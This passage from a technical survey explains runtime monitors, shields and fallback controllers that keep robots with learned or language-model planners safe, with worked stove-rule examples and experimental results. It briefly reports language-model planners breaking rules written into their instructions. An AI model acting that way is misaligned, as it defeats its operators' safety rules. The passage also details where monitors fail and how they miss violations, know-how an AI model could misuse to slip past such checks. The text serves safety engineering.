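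Filtering lets the planner pick the best of the safe options. Some learning algorithms accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes filtering easy to add. But a language model may not follow such a list, just as the planner in the Safety Chip tests broke rules in its instructions, so its output also needs to be checked.

Correcting a choice works with almost any planner, but it can interfere with learning. If the planner requests goto(porch) but the shield runs stove_off instead, and the robot earns a reward, the learning algorithm may credit the reward to goto(porch). Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action the robot carried out. They also suggest replacing an unsafe choice with a similar one or with the planner's second choice.

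In one simulation, a drone had to deliver a package while a second drone could chase it. The shield was designed for worst-case behavior by the second drone. Over five training runs, the shielded drone never collided with anything and learned to make the delivery much faster than an unshielded one, because it didn't have to learn from crashes how to avoid the other drone.

That result holds for the grid in the simulation. If the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield will let the robot enter it. For a hierarchical controller, each move in the game is a whole option, so the shield can be no more reliable than the action contracts.

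### Allowing a small risk

A worst-case shield is of little use if every choice carries some risk. A finger may slip on the knob or a sensor may fail, and if the model allows either to happen at any time, the shield may block every action. A probabilistic shield accounts for how likely these failures are.

Let $x_h(s)$ be the lowest probability, under the safest possible behaviour, that the robot reaches an unsafe state within $h$ steps of state $s$. It equals 1 if $s$ is already unsafe. Otherwise $x_0(s)=0$, and for longer horizons

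$$x_h(s)=\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x_{h-1}(s').$$

The sum is the risk of taking action $a$ now and acting as safely as possible afterwards. The shield permits $a$ if this risk is at most a chosen limit $\varepsilon$. The horizon $h$ must be finite because even a very unlikely accident will almost certainly happen if the robot runs forever.

The risk over a whole task can exceed the limit even if every choice stays within it. Könighofer and colleagues describe a robot that makes four choices in a row, each between a harmless action A and an action B with a 10% chance of disaster. With a limit of 10%, the shield permits B at the first choice because the robot could choose A from then on. It permits B at each later choice for the same reason, so a robot that always chooses B has about a 34% chance of disaster ($1-0.9^4$).

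A stricter shield could keep a running total of the risks taken, but such shields are harder to compute and may forbid an action because of an earlier risk that caused no harm. An engineer who wants to limit the risk over the whole evening therefore can't use the same number as the limit for each option.

The limit also affects how well the robot does its job. In a second simulation by Könighofer and colleagues, wind had a 5% chance of pushing a drone off course in each grid cell. The shield looked 20 steps ahead, with risk limits of 0%, 3% and 5%. Lower limits led to fewer crashes. With a limit of 0%, the drone flew the long way round a building, while with 3% or 5% it learned a slightly wider path between the buildings. The drone learned faster and received higher rewards with the 3% and 5% limits than with a zero limit or no shield.

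### The safety of a whole option

To calculate these risks, the shield needs the probability of every possible outcome, which nobody knows for a real kitchen. Probabilistic Option Shielding (POS), the method of Ascari and colleagues, instead learns the risk of each option from experience.

It extends an existing method that rates single motor steps. An engineer writes the safety rules as a logic program whose facts can be uncertain, such as a 2% chance that someone is standing to the robot's left. From these facts the program calculates $P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)$, the probability that motor action $a$ is safe in state $s$. For an option $o$ that lasts $T$ steps, POS multiplies the ratings of the steps and averages over all the ways the option might run:

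$$P(\text{safe}\mid s,o)=\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}P(\text{safe}\mid s_t,a_t)\right].$$

If an option takes five steps and each is safe with probability 0.99, the option is safe with probability $0.99^5 = 0.951$. A thirty-second walk at five steps a second has 150 steps, so the probability that the whole walk is safe is only 0.22. Small errors in the step ratings can therefore cause large errors in the estimated safety of a long option.

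Multiplying the ratings is correct only if the risks at different steps are independent once the path is known. Suppose the 1% risk at every step comes from the same doubt about whether a shape by the door is a child. The total risk is then 1%, and multiplying the ratings makes the walk look far more dangerous than it is.

To avoid following every possible run to its end, Ascari and colleagues rewrite the formula one step at a time. After a step, the option either ends, in which case there is nothing more to multiply, or continues from the new state $s'$. With $\beta(s')$ as the probability that it ends there,

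$$P(\text{safe}\mid s,o)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\bigl(\beta(s')+(1-\beta(s'))\,P(\text{safe}\mid s',o)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

In the five-step example, the probability is 0.99 before the last step, $0.99\times0.99=0.980$ one step earlier, and so on back to 0.951 before the first step. They prove that if an option can't last longer than $N$ steps, applying the formula $N$ times gives the exact answer from any starting guess.

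The formula still averages over next states whose probabilities the robot doesn't know. POS therefore keeps an estimate $\hat P$, called a safety critic, in a table or a neural network. After each step, it uses the state that the robot actually reached to calculate a target

$$y_t=P(\text{safe}\mid s_t,a_t)\bigl[\beta(s_{t+1})+(1-\beta(s_{t+1}))\,\hat P(\text{safe}\mid s_{t+1},o)\bigr]$$

and moves the old estimate for $s_t$ and $o$ part of the way towards it:

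$$\hat P_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\hat P_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,y_t.$$

Suppose the current estimate is 0.90, the step just taken was 0.99 safe, and the option continues from a state with an estimate of 0.96. The target is $0.99\times0.96=0.950$. With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1, the estimate rises to 0.905. Over many runs, likely outcomes influence the estimate more often than unlikely ones, so the robot doesn't need to know the probability of each outcome.

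An option's safety does not depend on why the planner chose it. Data collected under one planner can therefore train the critic for another, as long as the options stay the same.

### Making a risky option less likely

POS uses the critic to adjust the planner's preferences. If the planner would choose option $o$ with probability $\Pi(o\mid s)$, the adjusted probability is

$$\Pi^+(o\mid s)=\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid s,o)\,\Pi(o\mid s)}{\sum_{o'}P(\text{safe}\mid s,o')\,\Pi(o'\mid s)}.$$

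Consider a planner that strongly prefers the riskier of two options.

| | Planner's probability | Probability of being safe | Product | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier option | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Safer option | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.32 |

The robot will still choose the riskier option about two times in three. The chance that its chosen option is safe rises only from 0.59 to 0.64, whereas a shield that blocked every option below 0.9 would raise it to 0.95. If all the options are equally dangerous, the adjustment changes nothing. POS excludes an option only if the critic estimates its probability of being safe as zero, so a robot near a lit stove also needs a hard limit.

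The adjustment does help a robot that is still learning, because it steers the robot away from danger without stopping it from exploring. Ascari and colleagues tested this in LogiCity, a simulated grid city. About half of the runs took place at school time, with pedestrians standing on the shortest route to the goal. The robot had four options, each taking it to the next intersection in one direction.

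The large map measured 43 by 43 cells and had a military zone that the robot must never enter. The smaller map measured 23 by 23, and on each step the robot had a 30% chance of repeating its previous movement instead of making the one it had chosen. A robot that tried to turn away from a pedestrian at the last moment could therefore still hit them.

The comparison covered five other methods, all based on the learning algorithm PPO. Two chose single steps, one without protection and one with the older step-by-step shield. The other three chose options, one with no safety method, one with a fixed penalty for each violation, and one with a penalty that adjusted to keep violations under a limit. Every method trained for 500,000 steps with each of ten random seeds. The table shows how much POS reduced violations during training.

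| Map | Compared with | Critic trained beforehand | Critic trained during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Options, no safety method | Close to zero violations | 87% fewer |
| Large | Options, adjustable penalty | Close to zero violations | 83% fewer |
| Small | Options, adjustable penalty | 99% fewer | 80% fewer |
| Small | Options, fixed penalty | 99% fewer | 79% fewer |
| Small | Single steps, step-by-step shield | 98% fewer | 75% fewer |

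On the large map, the methods missing from the table had few violations but did not learn to reach the goal. On the small map, every method learned a nearly optimal route, so the comparison there with the step-by-step shield is the clearest evidence that looking ahead to the end of an option helps.

The figures for the critic trained beforehand presumably leave out any violations during its data collection. Results for a robot that has to learn in someone's home should be closer to those in the last column.

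Ascari and colleagues assumed that the safety rules were correct and the sensors free of noise. With perfect sensors, each step is either safe or unsafe, so the tests don't show how well the method works when readings are uncertain. They also fixed the options in advance, and the options took the robot only as far as the next intersection.

### When a rule outlasts the option

The critic's estimate covers only the steps up to the end of the current option. On evening B, stove_on and goto(porch) therefore both get high ratings, although together they break the stove rule.

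Adding the monitor's state $q$ to the robot's state $s$ solves part of the problem. The critic then estimates $P(\text{safe}\mid s,q,o)$, and a step counts as unsafe if it would take the monitor automaton to Bad. For goto(porch), the estimate is close to 1 when $q$ is Off and 0 when $q$ is On. However, the critic needs a separate set of estimates for each monitor state.

This still doesn't reveal the danger in stove_on. Whether lighting the burner leads to a violation depends on what the planner chooses next, and the option's safety leaves that choice out. To include it, an engineer can define $R(s,q)$ as the probability that the robot obeys the rule for the rest of the job:

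$$R(s,q)=\sum_o\Pi(o\mid s,q)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(s',q')\bigr],\qquad R(s,\text{Bad})=0.$$

Here $s'$ and $q'$ are the states of the robot and the monitor when option $o$ ends, and $R$ equals 1 if the job finishes without a violation. This quantity depends on how the planner chooses options, so data from a different planner can no longer be used to estimate it. An engineer who replaces the planner has to estimate the risk again.

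### Predicting from recorded behaviour

ProbGuard, the source of the dinner example, estimates this kind of long-range risk. Wang, Wei and two colleagues developed it to warn earlier than systems such as AgentSpec, which react once a rule's condition is met. It treats the planner, the motor policy and the surroundings as a single process and learns how that process usually behaves.

An engineer first chooses a few true-or-false facts that matter for the rule. The strict stove rule needs only two, whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is an abstract state, and "stove on, robot outside" is the unsafe one. Because the dinner rule has a ten-minute allowance, it needs a third fact, whether the robot has been away too long.

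ProbGuard then records the robot at work and counts how often one abstract state follows another. It uses these counts to build a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present state. In the paper's stove example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off at 184 recorded steps. The stove was on in the next state after 31 of those steps, so the estimated probability of that transition is 16.85%.

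During a run, ProbGuard works out the current abstract state and uses the chain to calculate the probability that the robot will never reach an unsafe state. If this probability falls below a threshold $\theta$, ProbGuard raises an alarm. A higher threshold makes the monitor stricter.

Suppose the traces show that, at each step with the stove on, the robot leaves the kitchen with probability 0.1, switches the stove off with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays where it is. Let $p$ be the probability that it eventually leaves with the stove on. It can do so at this step, or stay and face the same situation again:

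$$p=0.1+0.6p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{0.1}{0.4}=0.25.$$

The probability of staying safe is 0.75. With a threshold of 0.8, the alarm sounds as soon as the burner is lit. With a threshold of 0.7, it doesn't sound while the robot remains in the kitchen.

Neither threshold works well. The higher one interrupts the robot every time it cooks, although three evenings in four would have ended safely. The lower one gives no warning until the robot has left. The abstract state is the same on safe and dangerous evenings, so the estimate can't distinguish them. The engineer has to add a relevant fact to that state, such as whether the robot has a parcel request waiting.

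| State, with the stove on | Leaves | Switches off | Stays | Request arrives | Probability of staying safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No parcel request | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Parcel request waiting | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | – | 0.17 |

With these invented but plausible numbers, a threshold of 0.8 triggers no alarm during ordinary cooking but triggers one when the parcel request arrives, before the planner sends a request to leave.

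The calculation treats switching the stove off as the end of the job. If the chain allowed the robot to cook again every day, the probability of an eventual violation would approach 1. An engineer monitoring a robot indefinitely should therefore calculate the risk over a fixed period. In the simpler chain, the risk is 0.10 over one step, 0.16 over two and 0.20 over three.

Rules with deadlines need the monitor automaton as well as the chain. For a traffic rule such as "start moving within ten seconds of a green light", ProbGuard combines the chain with an automaton that counts down from 100, one step per tenth of a second. Each state of the combined model includes the car's situation and the time left, so a violation is again a state to avoid.

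### ProbGuard in simulated homes and cars

The household tests used tasks from SafeAgentBench, a set of simulated chores, some of them hazardous. The planner was GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. Wang and Wei's team recorded 30 runs of each task to learn its chain, then compared two responses to an alarm. One stopped the robot, and the other added a description of the risk to the planner's instructions and let it replan.

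| Response to an alarm | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Re-prompt the planner | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest stopping rule cut unsafe outcomes by 93.60%, but the robot finished only about one task in ten. Re-prompting at the same threshold cut them by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original completion rate. With re-prompting, the robot completed about as many tasks as it did with stopping at a threshold of 0.3, and had half as many unsafe runs. An alarm's value therefore depends heavily on how the robot responds. But re-prompting only advises the planner, and about one run in seven still ended unsafely.

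The driving tests used Apollo, a simulator for self-driving cars, and seven scenarios in which the car broke a traffic law or crashed. ProbGuard gave some warning in all seven. For four of them, the table shows how many seconds before the violation the alarm sounded. It also shows how often alarms sounded in a separate set of safe runs.

| | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
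| Failure to stop at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Failure to stop at a red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Collision on a left turn | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Another collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Alarms in safe runs | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from a threshold at which the alarm also sounded in every safe run, so it has no practical value. At a threshold of 0.3 there were no false alarms, but three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. The calculation takes about a tenth of a second, so a warning of 0.01 seconds would come too late to use. Wang and Wei suggest running the monitor only once or twice a second to save computing time, but that could also miss the 0.34-second warning.

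The ProbGuard paper compares its monitor with REDriver, an older one that raises an alarm when a robustness score falls too low. At its least sensitive setting, REDriver gave no advance warning in three of the seven scenarios. The comparison doesn't include REDriver's false alarms, so it is hard to judge which monitor is better overall.

For household tasks, the calculation at first took 430 milliseconds per decision. Since the chain doesn't change during a run, the researchers calculated the answer for every state in advance and had the monitor look it up. The lookup took 28 milliseconds with 16 abstract states and under 50 with 32, much less than a language model needs for a decision. But 32 states represent only five true-or-false facts, and each further fact can double the number of states.

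### Sparse traces and changed behaviour

Thirty recorded runs are too few to estimate the risk precisely. If the robot left a lit stove in eight of them, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 12% to 46%. The probability of staying safe could then be anywhere from about 54% to 88%, so the monitor can't reliably determine whether it is above or below a threshold of 0.7 or 0.8.

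Wang and Wei calculated that, for driving, they would need 185 to 1,016 runs to be 95% confident that the estimate is within ten percentage points of the true value. For household tasks, where they aimed for a stronger guarantee, they would need 530 to about 100,000. They used 30 runs to see whether the monitor would be useful with little data, and don't claim that their tests meet these bounds. Even if the tests did, the true value behind an estimate of 0.75 could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.85, a range that includes both thresholds.

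Simple counting gives a probability of zero to any rare event that the recorded runs missed. If the robot never left a lit stove in those runs, the alarm can never sound in advance. The household version of ProbGuard therefore adds one to the count of every transition that the engineer considers possible. With 30 visits to a state, three possible next states and no recorded case of leaving, this gives leaving a probability of $1/33$, or about 3%. The driving version uses simple counting, because the car stays in the same abstract state for more than 99.9% of steps and the added counts would require far too many runs. As a result, it treats any transition missing from its recordings as impossible.

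More runs won't correct the risk estimate if the abstract states leave out something important. For example, a robot that washed its gripper after handling chicken and one that only wiped it may be in the same abstract state, so the chain will give both the same risk. The guarantee doesn't cover this error because it assumes that the abstract states are adequate. If the abstract states also included the state of a monitor automaton that records washing, they would distinguish the two cases.

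Interventions can also make the chain out of date, because ProbGuard learns it from a robot that receives no warnings. Suppose ProbGuard raises an alarm at an estimated risk of 0.75 and the planner sends the robot to switch the stove off. Until the robot reaches the knob, the abstract state is still "stove on, robot in kitchen", so the estimate stays at 0.75 and the alarm sounds again. But if, after a warning, the robot leaves the kitchen with probability 0.01 at each step and switches the stove off with probability 0.8, the true risk is only about 1%.

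An engineer can add "the planner has received a warning" to the abstract state and record new runs with the monitor switched on. Changing the planner also requires new recordings. ProbGuard does not update its chain while the robot is working, so someone has to notice when the robot's behaviour changes.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

Every monitor that reports a probability needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and moving that threshold trades false alarms against missed violations. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) studied this tradeoff with *SMARLA*, a monitor that predicts violations from a learning agent's Q-values, which are its estimates of the future reward from each action. SMARLA groups situations with similar Q-values and records which groups have come up so far in the run. A random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, uses this record to estimate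 the probability that the run will end in a violation.

Because the trees often disagree, the estimate has a confidence interval. The researchers compared three ways of raising an alarm: when the upper end of the interval reaches 50%, when the estimate itself does, or when the lower end does. They ran 1,000 simulated episodes of each of three standard tasks and let every episode continue after an alarm to see whether the alarm was justified.

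| Alarm when 50% is reached by | Car climbing a hill | Cart balancing a pole | Motorway driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper end of the interval | Step 21, 2 false alarms | Step 41, 11 false alarms | Step 4, 46 false alarms |
| The estimate | Step 33, 1 false alarm | Step 49, 2 false alarms | Step 4, 40 false alarms |
| Lower end of the interval | Step 44, 1 false alarm | Step 57, no false alarms | Step 4, 38 false alarms |

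The step counts are averages. In the hill and cart tasks, waiting for more certainty delayed the alarm but prevented most of the few false alarms. Using the upper end of the interval, SMARLA predicted all 132 violations in the hill task and all 99 in the cart task. In the driving task, it predicted only 40 of 59 collisions, and waiting for more certainty hardly reduced the false alarms. Changing the threshold can't compensate for giving the monitor too little information.

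If the counts are comparable, false alarms outnumbered correct ones in the driving task, even though the 46 false alarms amount to fewer than 5% of the safe runs. The imbalance gets worse as danger becomes rarer. Suppose a household robot would leave the stove lit on one evening in 100, and its monitor catches 90% of these cases and gives a false alarm on 5% of safe evenings. Over 1,000 evenings, the monitor will give nine correct alarms and about 50 false ones, and a family may well switch it off.

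SMARLA would also be a poor choice for the stove rule. It records which groups of situations have occurred but not their order, so it may not distinguish a robot that switches the stove off before going to the porch from one that switches it off afterwards. It also needs Q-values, which a planner based on a language model doesn't normally have.

The right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Let $C_{\text{harm}}$ be the cost of a violation and $C_{\text{stop}}$ the cost of interrupting the robot, and suppose that an interruption always prevents the violation. Interrupting is worthwhile when $(1-P_{\text{safe}})\,C_{\text{harm}}$ is greater than $C_{\text{stop}}$, so the threshold should be

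$$\theta=1-\frac{C_{\text{stop}}}{C_{\text{harm}}}.$$

If a kitchen fire is 10,000 times as bad as an interrupted dinner, the threshold should be 0.9999. No estimate from 30 runs is accurate enough for that threshold, and the alarm would sound almost every time the robot cooked.

For the stove, the exact check is therefore the better trigger. Blocking the walk when the planner requests goto(porch) is early enough, so there is no need to estimate how likely the robot is to leave. Probabilities are more useful when danger builds up without a single decisive request, as when a car approaches a traffic light too fast or a pan of oil slowly overheats.

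## What the monitor can do when it finds danger

If the planner requests goto(porch) while the stove is on, the monitor can reject the request. The robot then stays in the kitchen, but the burner is still lit and the parcel is still outside. Stronger interventions can also deal with the burner, but they require more from the robot and can create new dangers.

### Refusing, replacing and replanning

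To refuse an option, the monitor must sit between the planner and the lower controller, so that no option starts without its approval. In 2004, Py and Ingrand of the French laboratory LAAS described R2C, an early checker of this kind. R2C kept track of which of the robot's functions were running and compared each new request with rules about what could run together. For example, if a rover must keep still while its camera takes a picture, such a checker can reject a request to drive.

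The monitor can safely refuse a request only when the robot can wait. A robot holding a pan of hot oil, for example, can't wait for long. The planner may also repeat the request unless the monitor sends it the reason for the refusal.

The monitor can instead run a different option. *SOTER on ROS* (2020), a safety framework for the Robot Operating System, gives examples with two delivery robots. If both are heading for the same place, one waits until the other has finished. If a destination would take a robot out of its permitted area, the robot skips to the next one. If its battery is low, it drives to its charging station. When several monitors raise an alarm at once, the robot follows a priority order that the programmers set by hand, with collisions first, the boundary second and the battery last.

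A replacement action has to be safe to execute from the robot's current state, and the monitor has to report it to the planner. In the kitchen, the monitor could replace goto(porch) with stove_off. This would remove the danger but ruin a stew that the user wanted to keep simmering.

Asking for a new plan leaves that choice to the planner, which may have information about the stew. The planner needs an explanation of the problem and enough time to respond. The new plan also needs checking, because about one in seven runs still ended unsafely when Wang and Wei's monitor re-prompted the planner.

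### Interrupting an option partway

If the danger appears after an option has started, the monitor may have to interrupt it. Sutton and colleagues gave a rule for doing this to earn more reward. Let $Q(s,o)$ be the expected reward from continuing option $o$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ the expected reward if the planner chooses again. The robot interrupts the option when

$$Q(s,o)<V(s).$$

A safety monitor can use a different test and interrupt when continuing could take the monitor automaton to Bad.

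Interrupting an option can leave the robot in a state that no option was designed to start from. Suppose the stove burns gas, and stove_on first opens the valve and then lights the burner. If the monitor interrupts between these two steps, unburned gas flows into the kitchen. A learned motor policy may also perform badly when it starts with a half-open drawer or a cup at an odd angle, because its training may not have included such starts.

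### Why stopping is not always safe

An emergency stop works without the planner and works well when the robot's own movement is the danger. It won't turn off a lit burner, though, and some machines can't safely switch off their motors. A drone would fall out of the air, and a two-legged robot might fall on someone.

Each option therefore needs its own safe exit, a procedure that takes the robot from whatever state it is in to one where it can wait.

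| Moment of interruption | If the robot freezes | Safe exit |
|---|---|---|
| During stove_on, with the gas open but unlit | Gas escapes into the room | Turn the knob back and check that the gas is off |
| During goto(porch), with the stove on and the robot still in the kitchen | The burner stays lit, with the robot nearby | Return to the stove and run stove_off |
| During goto(porch), with the stove on and the robot in the hall | The burner stays lit in an empty kitchen | Return to the kitchen and run stove_off |
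| During fetch(parcel), with the stove off and the robot in the front doorway | The robot blocks the way out | Move aside and put the parcel down |

In the third case, the robot has already broken the strict stove rule, but the exit still limits the harm. An exit needs an action contract like any other option. If the quickest way back to the stove leads through the hall, an exit that starts in the kitchen could itself break the rule.

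Calling a person is the last resort when the robot has no safe exit, and it works only if someone can respond in time. In the dinner case, the user is on the phone. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a more extreme case from May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn and his F-16 went into a dive. It fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A voice in the cockpit warned him about his altitude and told him to pull up, and his instructor called three times over the radio, but he was unconscious and could not respond. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, recovering it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

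### Handing control to a fallback controller

The F-16's recovery system is an example of runtime assurance. The main controller, here a human pilot, flies the aircraft until a monitor detects that a crash is close, and then a simpler controller takes over. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, developed a programming framework that builds the same arrangement into robots. Each SOTER module has three parts:

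- The main controller does the job well, but nobody has proved it safe. It may be a neural network or a program from another company.
- The fallback controller is usually slower or more cautious, and engineers have verified that it keeps the robot safe.
- The decision module checks the robot's state at regular intervals and chooses which controller is in charge.

Let $\Delta$ be the time between checks and $S_{\text{safe}}$ the set of safe states. $\mathrm{Reach}(s,*,t)$ contains every state that the robot could enter within time $t$ from state $s$, whatever commands the main controller gives. The decision module switches to the fallback when

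$$\mathrm{Reach}(s,*,2\Delta)\not\subseteq S_{\text{safe}}.$$

The decision module switches to the fallback if any possible sequence of commands could make the robot unsafe within the next two intervals. If it checked only one interval ahead, it might detect no danger now, yet the robot could be at the edge of the safe set by the next check, with no time left for the fallback to act. Checking two intervals ahead leaves at least one interval after the next check, and the fallback will run at least once during it.

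$S_{\text{safe}}$ must exclude states where the robot has not yet broken a rule but can no longer avoid breaking one, such as when a car is too close to a cliff to stop in time. SOTER's guarantee requires that the fallback can keep the robot safe indefinitely from every state in $S_{\text{safe}}$.

To return control to the main controller, SOTER uses a smaller set, $S_{\text{safer}}$. From any state in this set, the robot must remain safe for at least $2\Delta$ under any commands:

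$$\mathrm{Reach}(S_{\text{safer}},*,2\Delta)\subseteq S_{\text{safe}}.$$

The main controller can therefore stay in charge for at least one interval before the decision module may have to take over again. The fallback must also be able to bring the robot into $S_{\text{safer}}$ within a finite time and keep it there for at least $\Delta$. Without this condition, the robot would still be safe, but it might stay under the fallback forever and never finish its job.

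Desai and colleagues prove that a module never leaves the safe set if it meets these conditions and both controllers run at least once per interval. The proof doesn't depend on how the main controller works, only on a list of the commands it could give. An engineer can therefore replace the main controller without repeating the proof, as long as the new one gives only commands on that list.

The drone's battery module shows the calculation with simple quantities. Let $b$ be the remaining charge, $c$ the most charge that any commands could use in $2\Delta$, and $L$ the charge needed to land from the greatest height. The fallback lands the drone when

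$$b-c<L.$$

If landing takes up to 12% of the charge and the drone can use up to 1% in two intervals, the fallback takes over when the charge drops below 13%. The main controller regains control only when the charge is above 85%, so the drone can't take off again after a brief recharge.

### The drone experiments

Desai and colleagues compared three ways of flying a drone through a series of points. The main controller alone took an average of 10 seconds but could overshoot its turns and hit obstacles. The fallback alone took 24 seconds. With SOTER switching between them, the drone took 14 seconds, so it kept most of the main controller's speed.

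In a longer simulated test, a drone visited randomly chosen points for 104 hours and covered about 1,500 kilometres. The main controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time. A fallback took over and avoided a possible failure 109 times, but the drone crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. If the 109 successful takeovers don't include the crashes, nearly a quarter of the emergencies ended in a crash.

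In all 34 crashes, the decision module had switched correctly, but the computer did not run the fallback in time. The proof assumes that every program runs on schedule, so the crashes don't contradict it. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when programs run, would prevent such crashes, but they did not test one. The crashes occurred even though their case study left out wind and moving obstacles and assumed accurate information about the drone's position.

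### How much time the robot has

Suppose a household robot moves at 1 m/s, can brake at 0.5 m/s², and checks for danger every 0.5 seconds. A danger may appear just after a check, in which case the robot travels another 0.5 metres before it notices. Braking then takes two seconds and one more metre, so the robot needs 1.5 metres of clearance. In general, for speed $v$, braking rate $a$, check interval $\Delta$ and computing delay $\tau$, the required clearance is

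$$d=v(\Delta+\tau)+\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The 1.5-metre figure holds only if the monitor and the brakes both respond immediately. In SOTER, the fallback may not start until one interval after the decision, which would add another half metre.

The delay becomes the largest term when the monitor is slow. The table combines response times from the monitors that check whether an option has succeeded with an assumed interval of half a second between checks. The last column gives the highest speed at which the robot could still stop within three metres, the distance from the stove to the doorway.

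| Monitor | Delay | Clearance needed at 1 m/s | Highest speed with 3 m of clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No computing delay | 0 s | 1.5 m | 1.5 m/s |
| CARE's geometric check | 0.24 s | 1.74 m | 1.4 m/s |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.40 s | 4.9 m | 0.66 m/s |
| Agia's vision-language model | 14 s | 15.5 m | 0.2 m/s |

These figures understate the distance that slow monitors require. If GPT-4.1 begins a new check only after it finishes the last one, the interval between checks is also 3.4 seconds, and the robot needs 7.8 metres. Better brakes would help little, because even a robot that could stop instantly would need 3.9 metres at 1 m/s with a 3.4-second delay and half-second checks.

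A monitor that takes seconds to run can still be used to approve or block an option before it starts, if the robot can wait safely for the result. While the robot is moving, it needs a faster check. For the stove rule, looking up the automaton's next state takes almost no time, so the main delays come from the sensors and the brakes.

### Protecting the plan and the movement together

A robot can crash because its plan goes through a wall, or because it drifts away from a good plan. Desai and colleagues gave the drone a module for each problem. At the planning level, a module checks that the planned path avoids obstacles. They tested it by putting bugs into a planner so that some of its paths led to collisions. At the motion level, another module keeps the drone close to the path. If both modules work, the drone avoids the obstacles. The battery module sits between these levels and passes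 the plan along unchanged unless the charge is low, in which case it substitutes a landing plan.

The guarantees for separate modules combine if no two modules control the same output and each guarantee holds whatever the other modules do. The second condition can be hard to meet in a home. Suppose the planning fallback sends the robot back to switch off the stove, but a child is standing in the way and the motion module stops the robot. This prevents a collision but leaves the burner lit. The planning module can't guarantee that the stove will be off within ten minutes if the motion module may hold the robot still for longer. Desai and colleagues leave the coordination of such fallback switches to future work.

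Xiong, Agarwal and Jagannathan (2022), in *HiSaRL*, connect the two levels more closely. Their planner produces a series of subgoals for a robot vacuum cleaner, and a learned controller drives the robot from one to the next. A second neural network learns a Lyapunov function $V$, a number that is zero at the subgoal, positive everywhere else, and should fall at every step as the robot approaches. If $V$ has these properties, a robot that enters the region

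$$\{\,g+x : V(x)<C\,\}$$

around subgoal $g$ will stay inside it. The planner places the subgoals so that neighbouring regions overlap and none contains an obstacle.

A runtime shield then tracks the robot. While the robot is in the region around the last subgoal or the next one, it heads for the next subgoal. If it leaves both regions, the shield sends it back to the last subgoal by giving the same learned controller a different target. This requires no separate fallback controller, but a fault in the learned controller can also affect the recovery.

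To test the shield, the researchers disturbed the controller in a simulated passage between cats, where the robot would hit one if it strayed more than 30 cm from its path. When they corrupted only the controller's readings of the robot's state, the robot never strayed more than 15 cm. When they also attacked the Lyapunov function, the first violation occurred with errors of 4 cm on 60% of steps. The function can also fail without an attack, since up to 0.3% of the robot's movements in test data broke its mathematical conditions. Xiong and colleagues state that their method provides no verifiable guarantee because it does not use a model of how the robot moves.

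*Model-free Neural Lyapunov Control for Safe Robot Navigation*, a follow-up by Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, trains the controller and the Lyapunov function together. At each step, the monitor picks a temporary target between two points on the path. It looks for one whose surrounding region contains the robot but no hazard, and prefers a large region because small ones make the robot move slowly. The researchers tested four simulated robots on maps with 8, 32 or 128 hazard zones. They compared the method with a controller that had learned from penalties to avoid hazards and followed waypoints from the same planning algorithm. The table gives the results for 100 runs of each robot on the hardest map.

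| Robot | Entered a hazard, new method | Entered a hazard, penalty-trained controller | Reached the goal, new method | Reached the goal, penalty-trained controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner | 3% | 83% | 97% | 15% |
| Simple point robot | 6% | 45% | 94% | 9% |
| Car | 2% | 98% | 98% | 2% |
| Four-legged robot | 8% | 44% | 92% | 10% |

Across all the maps, robots entered a hazard in 8–98% of runs with the penalty-trained controller and in 0–8% with the new method, though with the new method they usually took more steps to reach the goal. Xiong and colleagues changed both the controller and the monitoring, and did not test the new controller with the monitor switched off, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from the monitor.

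### Correcting motor commands

Instead of switching controllers, a motion-level filter can change a dangerous command by as little as possible. Engineers often build such filters from control barrier functions. A barrier function $b(s)$ is zero or positive when the robot is safe and negative when it is not. At every step, the filter chooses the command $u$ closest to the requested command $u_{\text{req}}$ that prevents $b$ from falling too fast:

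$$\min_u\;\|u-u_{\text{req}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot b(s,u)\ge-\alpha\,b(s).$$

Here $\dot b$ is the rate at which $b$ changes, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. For a robot heading towards a wall, $b$ can be the remaining distance. The constraint then limits the speed to $\alpha$ times that distance. With $\alpha=0.5$ per second, a robot commanded to move at 1 m/s can keep that speed until it is two metres from the wall. At one metre it slows to 0.5 m/s, and at 20 cm to 0.1 m/s. It never has to brake harder than 0.5 m/s², which the base in the earlier example can manage.

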